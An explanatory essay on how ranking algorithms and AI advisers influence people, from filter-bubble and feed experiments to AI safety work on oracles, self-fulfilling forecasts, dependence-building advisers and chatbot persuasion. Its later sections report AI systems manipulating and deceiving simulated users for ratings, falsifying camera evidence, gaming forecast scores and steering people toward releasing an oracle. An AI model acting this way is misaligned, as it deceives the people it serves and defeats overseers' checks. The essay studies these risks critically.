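In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the American activist Eli Pariser warned that personalised ranking would trap people among views they already held. If a user clicks mostly on left-wing articles, the algorithm predicts more such clicks and shows more left-wing articles, which leaves the user with little else to click on. The user may not realise that other people see different articles.

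The feedback loop is plausible, but later research found less of it than Pariser feared. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles. In the paper's own data from X, formerly Twitter, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts Democrats saw in a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow, and 9.3% in the algorithmic feed. These Democrats were in a bubble mostly because of the accounts they chose to follow. However, the algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side.

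### Facebook's experiments on voting and mood

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message at the top of the feeds of about 60 million adult users. It encouraged them to vote, linked to polling places, and showed the faces of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the faces, and about 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012).

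People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The message without faces had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the faces produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 from people who saw them and 280,000 from those people's close friends. The second figure is less certain because it depends on a statistical model of how voting spreads between friends. But *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), which repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, again found a significant rise in turnout.

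This experiment changed whether people voted but did not try to change whom they preferred. But the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that Facebook could tip a close election by sending such a message only to one candidate's supporters. He called this digital gerrymandering. It would work without changing any voter's mind, and the reminder would seem harmless to everyone who received it.

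Facebook also tested whether the emotional tone of a feed affects the people who read it. For one week in January 2012, it hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. In one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user opened the feed. In another group, the same applied to posts containing a negative word. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014).

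Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative words per thousand. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction. A sociologist pointed out on The Society Pages that with such a large sample, even tiny differences are statistically significant. The study also measured words instead of feelings, and users may write less cheerfully out of politeness when their friends are gloomy.

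The effect on how much people wrote was larger. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, so a company that wants engagement has a commercial reason to keep emotional posts in the feed.

The study became notorious mainly because nobody had asked users whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and his co-authors treated users' agreement to Facebook's general terms on data use as consent. *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), by the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish but raised the concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

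### Search order and undecided voters

In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments on whether the order of search results can change how people vote. Epstein (2023) later included the paper in written testimony to the US Senate. The 4,556 participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then said again whom they would vote for. In each experiment, everyone could open the same web pages, and only the order of the pages differed.

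In the first four experiments, Epstein and Robertson asked Americans about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, whom few of them knew. They measured what they called vote manipulation power, the percentage increase in supporters of the candidate each group's search results favoured. In the first experiment, 34 people saw results that favoured Gillard, and the number who supported her rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw results that favoured Abbott, and the number who supported him rose from 23 to 24. The combined total rose from 31 to 46, a vote manipulation power of 48.4%.

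In *Watching the watchers*, the German computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that this measure adds together two opposite manipulations, although a real manipulator would choose one. It also does not show that nearly all the movement in the first experiment was towards Gillard.

The fourth experiment, with 2,100 people from all 50 US states, gives a firmer result. The reported power of 37.1% compares the new supporters with the candidates' original supporters, who were only about half of each group. Beyond the change among people who saw a neutral order, each biased order moved 18 or 19 of every 100 participants. This is still a large effect for a few minutes of searching in which only the order of the results differed.

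The effect was much smaller among people who knew the candidates. In the fifth experiment, 2,150 Indian voters who had not yet voted in the 2014 national election saw results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. The reported power fell to 10.6%. Zweig calculates that the favoured candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the participants in each group. Ten of the 2,150 gave answers suggesting that they had noticed the bias, although the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings bothered them.

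Epstein and Robertson then estimated the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

One estimate of the margin a search engine could overturn is i × u × VMP, where i is the share of voters with internet access, u is the share of those who are undecided, and VMP is the vote manipulation power. With 80% online, 10% of them undecided and a VMP of 25%, a search engine could overturn a margin of 2%. Zweig objects that the estimate uses VMP as the share of undecided voters who can be swayed, when VMP is roughly twice that share. In an evenly split race between two candidates, this error cancels out because each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes.

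The 25% figure is harder to defend. Replacing it with the 10.6% that the researchers measured in a real campaign reduces the margin to about 0.8%. The researchers reached their widely quoted figure of "20% or more" only by excluding 56 Indian participants who reacted against the favoured candidate, assuming that a search engine could identify such people and leave them alone. The even more widely quoted 80% comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American sample. Researchers who check many subgroups will find some extreme figures by chance.

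The estimate also assumes that undecided voters look up the candidates and that the effect lasts until they vote. Participants gave their second answer right after the search, and Epstein and Robertson admit that the shift might be temporary. They expect repeated searches to strengthen it, and a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, reports larger shifts after repeated exposure to similarly biased content. These studies don't measure whether a real search engine favours a candidate, because the researchers built the biased rankings themselves.

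Epstein and colleagues repeated the test with 3,600 people in 39 countries, using the 2015 British election, and found a vote manipulation power of 39.0%. A banner warning which candidate the ranking favoured cut this to 22.1%, and labels beside every result cut it further, to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect completely.

### Changing the feed in the 2020 election

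During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes moving some of them from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months.

Guess and colleagues found that users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer posts with uncivil language or slurs. Yet the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization, including affective polarization (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

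Of two related experiments on Facebook, one reduced posts from like-minded sources and the other removed reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess. Garcia (2023) concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the studies show the limits of trying to reduce polarization by changing feeds.

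These results count against the idea that a ranked feed keeps people's opinions from changing day to day. If it did, opinions should have shifted during the three months without the algorithm. The results provide less evidence about how those opinions formed, because the participants had already used Facebook or Instagram before the experiment began.

### Two experiments on X

Researchers can also alter a feed without the platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A large language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and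 opposition to cooperation between parties.

The study took place in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants first spent three days with a normal feed. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed no posts, to avoid concerns about censorship.

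In the experiment reported in the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but the first estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended. In surveys inside the feed, those who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about five points more. By the final survey, neither group reported a significant difference in emotions.

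Most participants (74%) said the extension had not affected their experience of X. They also used X about as much as before, so a company might be able to demote hostile posts without reducing use much. Flagged posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts attracted more than non-political ones. An algorithm that ranks engaging posts higher could therefore promote hostile political posts along with other political posts, even if it doesn't favour the hostile ones.

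Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm instead of a modified feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The study therefore measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

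Switching it on moved opinions to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

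Across all questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small for one person but could matter in a close election if it affected many voters. It appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0% and 33.0%. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one, and posts from political activists made up 21.5% and 27.3%. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

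The experiment cannot show whether Elon Musk was responsible for the feed's slant towards right-wing content. He had owned X for more than six months by then and publicly endorsed Trump a year later. The gap in likes is what one would expect from a system that optimises engagement, and Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the algorithm favouring right-wing content before Musk bought the company. But researchers could not rule out a deliberate change to the algorithm's weights from the feed alone.

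### Why the results differ

The studies on Meta's platforms and on X seem to contradict each other, but they changed different things and asked different questions.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time | Feelings about the other party | Views on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological | Three months | No effect found | No effect found |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological | Seven weeks | No effect found | No effect found |
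| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to algorithmic | Seven weeks | No effect found | Moved to the right |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | About two points warmer or colder | Not measured |

The shortest experiment found an effect and the longest did not, so length cannot fully explain the different results. The type of change probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel each other out. On Facebook, for instance, it showed people less uncivil language but more untrustworthy content.

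The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Many people have supported the same party for decades, but few have a settled opinion about a new criminal investigation. Gauthier and colleagues would have found no political effect if they had asked only about parties.

Users who turn off X's algorithmic feed keep much of what it introduced them to, because they still follow the accounts they found through it. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. In a chronological feed, these users would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than users who had never switched.

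This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants may have chosen whom to follow under the algorithm's influence years earlier. It also fits a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook, losing both the ranking and the accounts they followed, became less polarized. But the explanation is uncertain, because the X users who had chosen the chronological feed may have been more open to the algorithm's influence than those who kept the default, in ways the researchers could not observe.

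All these experiments compare people living in the same society, so they can miss effects that reach everyone. If politicians and newspapers write angrier posts because such posts rank higher, people with a chronological feed will read them too. The two groups would then look alike even though the algorithm had affected both.

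## Why a system that only filters or advises may learn to steer

The feed experiments measured how ranking affects people, but they could not show why a system comes to favour one kind of content. Theorists have worked on that question since the early 2010s, mostly by studying a simpler system than a feed, which AI safety researchers call an oracle. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It cannot send an email, move money or operate a machine, so it changes the world only through what people do after reading its answers.

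### The case for an AI that only answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered oracles, AIs that only answer questions, as a way to use an AI that is far more intelligent than people and might have flawed goals. An AI that runs a power grid can do damage before anyone reacts, but a person can read an oracle's answer, think about it and ignore it. Even so, they found considerable difficulties in controlling an oracle. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, warned that people would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or could become dependent on the oracle. He still rated oracles strictly safer than AIs with more freedom to act.

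The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he uses "oracle" for both a tool without goals and an agent that can pursue its goals only by answering questions. Such an agent would have a reason to choose its answers for their effects.

The same summary quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that a powerful oracle could do without goals. To answer a hard question, a system has to decide what to look up and which ideas to pursue, which he regarded as already goal-directed. His argument shows that a good oracle must search well for an answer, but not that it must also favour some result in the world after it answers, and the danger of steering depends on its favouring one.

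Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly sealed AI can affect the world through its answers. They deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns its highest reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would lead someone to release it. An oracle that maximises its reward would then give that answer to any question. This conclusion depends on the assumptions, and nobody knows whether any answer would persuade a careful reader to release an oracle. But an oracle can also steer people in much less dramatic ways, and people readily turn to AI for answers. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people ask AI about personal matters, participants sought oracle-style answers more often from an AI than from a partner they believed to be human.

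### Forecasts that make themselves true

Dubarle worried about forecasts that fail because people react to them, but people's reactions can also make a forecast come true. Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that scholars have debated both effects since at least 1928.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's assumed formula for how they react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. Publishing 10% keeps most customers calm and the chance of a run at 10%, while publishing 90% causes enough panic to raise the chance to 90%.

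Customers would much prefer the first forecast, but a system trained only for accuracy has no reason to. A common way to score forecasts is to count a run as 1 and no run as 0, and to charge the forecaster the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. Applied to the bank, this gives:

| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
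| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast slightly overstates the risk of a run, but it also causes most of that risk. Under squared error, confident forecasts of predictable events score well, and a run is easier to predict when depositors are in full panic than when they may or may not withdraw their money. Training could push a system towards this forecast even though no one wanted the bank to fail.

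Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem can arise not just with squared error but with any scoring rule that makes honesty the single best policy when forecasts don't influence events. For each such rule, there are situations in which an honest, self-consistent forecast exists but a different forecast scores better. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this.

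Checking the AI's record may not expose the problem. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* notes that a run of true predictions normally counts in a forecaster's favour, even when nobody can explain the success. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two, in each of five rounds. After each round they saw the AI's prediction, their choice and their winnings. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because more people took both. An observer who looked only at the accuracy could have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting their choices.

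One remedy is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an oracle rewarded this way a counterfactual oracle. Usually people see the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards accuracy. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

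In one simulation, a company would make a profit of 6 if no forecast were published. Publishing a forecast changes the profit to 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast, so a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would be accurate after publication. The counterfactual oracle answers 6, which is wrong once published, but it gains nothing by moving the company's profit up or down. The design is also limited to questions that an automatic system can check later.

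Heitzig objects that a person who asks a question will read the answer, so a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it describes the wrong situation. He thinks people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. He worries that when several answers would each come true if given, a system could choose the one that brings about the result it favours. He would have the oracle report a range, calculated by a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run if no forecast is published. Publishing that figure would change the chance, publishing the new figure would change it again, and suppose that repeating this would eventually settle at 10%. The oracle would then answer "between 10% and 30%". He proves that an answer of this kind always exists, though a customer learns less from a range than from a single number.

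### Training that rewards changing the person

A system that predicts people's behavior can improve its score by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. For example, a news app that predicts what each reader will click is less accurate for someone with wide interests. Its score will improve if that reader starts clicking only on football stories, or deletes the app.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) names this effect in its title. Distributional shift is a change in the data a system encounters, and it is auto-induced if the system's own behaviour causes it. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions. In the news app, however, the developers wanted better predictions, but the system changed the readers.

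Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that merely exist and those that training leads a system to act on. In their simplest test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the right prediction for each was zero. The researchers added a loophole that made one number easier to predict in the next round if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the other. Programs trained in the ordinary way, with a correction after each prediction, almost never learned to use the loophole. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the programs often used the loophole, although the scoring rule was the same. Copies that had made their later predictions easier scored better, so they were less likely to be replaced.

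The team repeated this with a simulated news recommender. Selecting among 20 copies made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the simulated readers' interests more than ordinary training did. This extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the opportunity. The researchers had built readers whose interests could change, so the experiment shows that selection can speed up such change but not how changeable real readers are. They also moved each copy between separate groups of readers so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

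A company can create the same pressure without an unusual training method. If it tries several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the highest engagement at the end, it favours any version that made its users easier to engage during that month.

Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem, because their standards may have changed as well. Suppose a reader rates investigative reports 8 out of 10 and celebrity gossip 5. After a year of mostly gossip, the same reader rates reports 3 and gossip 9. A system trained on current ratings would count the year as a success, even though a year of mostly reports would have been better by the reader's original standards.

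*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical framework for such cases, in which an AI's actions can change the preferences used to judge those actions. It compares eight definitions of what the AI should aim for. Each one either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For example, a rule against changing anyone's tastes would stop the gossip feed but also a good music teacher.

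In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested what happens when the reward comes directly from users, for instance through a thumbs-up button. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users in realistic tasks. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating the others properly.

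This selectivity makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users receive manipulative replies, an auditor who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no manipulated users. Average ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the manipulated users give good ratings. The experiment shows that a reward for approval can produce targeted manipulation in language models without anyone asking for it. Because the users were simulated, it can't show how many real people would respond the same way.

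### A camera that shows the wrong thing

A system that controls the evidence about its own work can get a good score even more directly, by falsifying that evidence. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner checks a camera, and training rewards the AI whenever the picture shows the diamond in place. The AI can earn that reward by keeping thieves out, or by letting them take the diamond and altering what the camera shows.

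Asking the AI whether the diamond is still there may not help. During training, people can mark its answers right or wrong only when they know the truth. An AI that reports what it has worked out will get those questions right, but so will an AI that reports what a person would conclude from the picture. The two give different answers only when the picture is misleading, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to report what it has worked out "eliciting latent knowledge".

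An ordinary version of the story is an AI assistant that runs a small firm's customer service and also writes the owner's weekly report on it. If its reward depends on the owner's satisfaction, it could earn that reward by improving the service or by leaving the worst complaints out of the report. The owner would have to talk to some customers to find out which it had done.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI that has no stake in the effects of its answers. Its training data would separate facts from claims. A politician's speech, for example, would appear as "the politician said that crime is falling", and the AI would estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The AI would learn to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data, and no reward could depend on what happened after people read its answers.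 Developers also could not choose between finished versions by comparing how they performed after release, which would rule out the selection among copies that caused the trouble in Krueger and colleagues' tests. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, a separate program would choose among them by explicit rules that people could inspect.

The paper proves an upper limit on the chance that such training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they have not measured either. They also have no finished method for separating facts from claims,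 and they say that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### How reliance can grow

These examples mostly concern a system's effect on one forecast or one set of ratings. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies what happens over a long relationship between one person and one AI adviser. In its example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone. The driver could have ignored the advice on any given day.

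In the model, reliance is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. At a reliance of 0.3, the person does what the adviser directs in 30 rounds out of 100 and what they would have done anyway in the other 70. Reliance changes from one round to the next according to

e(next) = (1 − d) × e + h × (1 − e)

where e is reliance now, d is the share of it that fades each round, and h is how strongly the adviser's message builds dependence. The factor (1 − e) means that growth slows as reliance approaches 1. If h and d are both 0.01 in every round, growth and fading balance when reliance reaches 0.5.

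In each round, the adviser sends either its most useful answer, which leaves h at zero, or a slightly less useful reply that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the user. The adviser's reward is the user's approval. The second kind of reply immediately lowers approval by 0.1. But Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher, so approval also rises with reliance. With an approval gain of 1, an extra 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 to approval in every later round.

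Building dependence raises the adviser's total reward only if that reward gives enough weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, approval in the next round counts for 95% as much as approval now, and each later round counts for 95% as much as the one before it. Suppose h is 0.01 and reliance never fades. The first dependence-building reply then adds 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19 in discounted later approval, well above the 0.1 it gives up. At a discount factor of 0.9, it adds only 0.09. The gain equals the loss at a discount factor of 10/11, or about 0.909.

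| Discount factor | Later approval from the first dependence-building reply | What the best-scoring adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | Never builds dependence |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | Builds reliance to about 0.47 in 64 rounds, then stops |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Builds reliance to about 0.90 in 229 rounds, then stops |

The adviser stops because each further reply has less room to increase reliance. At a discount factor of 0.95, the gain shrinks from 0.19 to 0.1 by the time reliance reaches 0.47. From then on, the adviser gives only its most useful answers. Someone who inspected it then would find nothing wrong, although the user would still be following its advice about half the time.

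Oberman gives the user a choice in every round between a hard task they value and an easy alternative. Without advice, they would always choose the hard task, but the adviser always recommends the easy one. At a reliance of 0.47, they take the easy option in 47% of rounds, even though their goals haven't changed and nobody has forced them.

### What caps and resets protect

A safety check before release would not prevent this. Suppose an inspector confirms on the first day that the user ignores the adviser, and then requires that no message move the user's behaviour by more than current reliance allows. Every message passes, even as reliance keeps rising, because reliance is by definition the most a message can move behaviour. Oberman proves that checking only the starting level of reliance cannot guarantee a useful limit on the eventual loss, because the loss also depends on how far into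 the future the adviser's reward extends.

A cap imposed from outside works better. A hospital could show doctors an AI's advice for only one patient in ten, so that the AI could never direct more than 10% of their decisions. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, a 10% cap limits the user's loss to 10% per round. The general guarantee is much weaker, because errors in one round can affect every later one. At a discount factor of 0.95, a 1% cap guarantees only that the user's loss, compared with what they could have secured alone, is at most 20% of the largest possible loss. A cap of 5% or more guarantees nothing. Under any cap, the adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the limit.

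Resetting the user's reliance to zero at the end of each session can remove the adviser's reason to build dependence, because the adviser has only the rest of the session to regain the score it loses by doing so. With a discount factor of 0.95, a dependence-building reply at the start of a 15-round session loses 0.1 and regains 0.097. In a 16-round session it regains 0.102. The best-scoring adviser therefore builds dependence in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round sessions.

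The change at 16 rounds is small, since the adviser sends just one such reply and raises reliance only to 0.01. If an adviser builds dependence anyway, a reset does not limit what it can do within a session. With h at 0.1, it could raise reliance to 0.77 by the fifteenth round. A company can also erase its assistant's memory far more easily than its users' habits. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance return to a level above zero, in which case a trusting user starts every session already exposed.

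Neither a cap nor a reset undoes the effects of earlier advice. Suppose an adviser recommends every month that a farmer sell the family farm, and a cap ensures that the farmer follows the advice only 5% of the time. If a sale can't be reversed, the chance that the farmer still owns the farm after five years is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Oberman proves the general point with a similar case, in which one bad state is impossible to leave. Many real decisions, such as choosing a restaurant, are easier to reverse, and caps and resets work better for those.

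### How much depends on the assumptions

Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance and does not derive this from evidence. The assumption is plausible because people who check less find fewer mistakes. But people who rely heavily on bad advice also suffer more from it, and may then give worse ratings. The result depends heavily on the size of the approval gain. If the gain were 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.909 to about 0.952, and an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 would never build dependence. If there were no gain, no adviser would build dependence, whatever its discount factor.

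The model also assumes that people don't learn from bad advice. Reliance depends on how strongly messages build dependence, not on whether the advice was good, so a driver whom the assistant sends down a flooded road trusts it just as much the next day. Oberman made this assumption to find guarantees that hold in the worst case. The experiment with the boxes gives it some support, since predictions kept influencing people who had seen them fail repeatedly, but the experiment lasted only five rounds. Even a little fading would change the threshold, which would again be about 0.952 if reliance fell by 5% a round.

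Real users can also use advice without following it. A driver who hears an odd suggestion may guess that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. In the model, users can only follow the advice or ignore it.

Another limitation is that Oberman's result explains why a system trained for approval might make people depend on it, but not why it would then lead them somewhere they would not want to go. In his example, the adviser recommends the easy task whether or not it is building dependence, because Oberman wrote it that way. In a real system, the direction could come from an owner, a default slant or a goal the system acquired in training. Oberman answers that users lose control even with a kind adviser. If it always recommends what the user would have done anyway, the user is no worse off, but could not resist if the recommendations changed.

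The thresholds and the results on caps and resets are theorems about the model, as is Oesterheld and colleagues' result on honest forecasts. For reliance that fades, Oberman proves when it is not worth the adviser's effort to start building it, but he only computed the exact point at which the adviser stops building it, for four sets of numbers. The results on the recommender that changed its readers and the chatbots that targeted susceptible users come from simulations. It is still a conjecture that any assistant in ordinary use builds dependence because doing so is advantageous over many conversations.

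Real training may not find the best-scoring strategy. A model that learns only from ratings of single replies is not directly rewarded for approval that comes weeks later, so it resembles an adviser with a very low discount factor. It may still flatter people, because flattery can raise the immediate rating. But Krueger and colleagues' tests show how developers can reintroduce a longer horizon without noticing. If a developer trains models on single replies but chooses which one to keep by how many users are still active after three months, that choice rewards long-term dependence.

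Developers could test for this by training two copies of a model, one on short sessions and the other on long relationships with the same users, using the same rule to reward each reply. If Oberman is right, the second copy should send more replies that build dependence, mostly early in the relationship. If the model just has a habit of flattery, both copies should flatter about equally often, from the first conversation to the last.

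## Conversations with an AI that has been told to persuade

The users that Williams and Carroll's chatbots manipulated were simulated. Other researchers have measured how much a chatbot can change real people's views. They give a model a side to argue or a hidden goal, and ask people for their views before and after they talk to it. The researchers act as an owner who wants to steer users, so their results show what a deliberate instruction can achieve, but not how often owners give one.

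### Arguing about policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The models were told to persuade people of a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

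The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with the control group, they moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's position, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with it. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published at the same time, found smaller effects on Americans' views of presidential candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans each talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

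People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most. Trump supporters shifted almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters just over two towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. When the team repeated the experiment before national elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came in a test in which 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs with a chatbot. Few voters have a firm opinion on such a measure, which may explain the result. Similarly, Epstein's search rankings had most effect on people who didn't know the candidates.

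Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate changes less than one percentage point of votes. But these results are measured on a 0–100 rating scale, and a person's rating can change without changing their vote. For example, a Trump supporter whose rating of Harris relative to Trump rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for Trump.

### Facts and tailoring

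Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by giving models one of eight instructions. The plainest, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.34 points. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, more than any other. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences.

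When the researchers gave a model personal information, such as the person's age, party and reasons for their opinion, its persuasive effect grew by only 0.43 points on average. Models without this information could still respond to whatever the person wrote, so the figure measures only the value of having a profile beforehand. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), an earlier experiment with written messages, found no significant advantage from tailoring. However, Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages written to suit a person's psychological profile were more persuasive.

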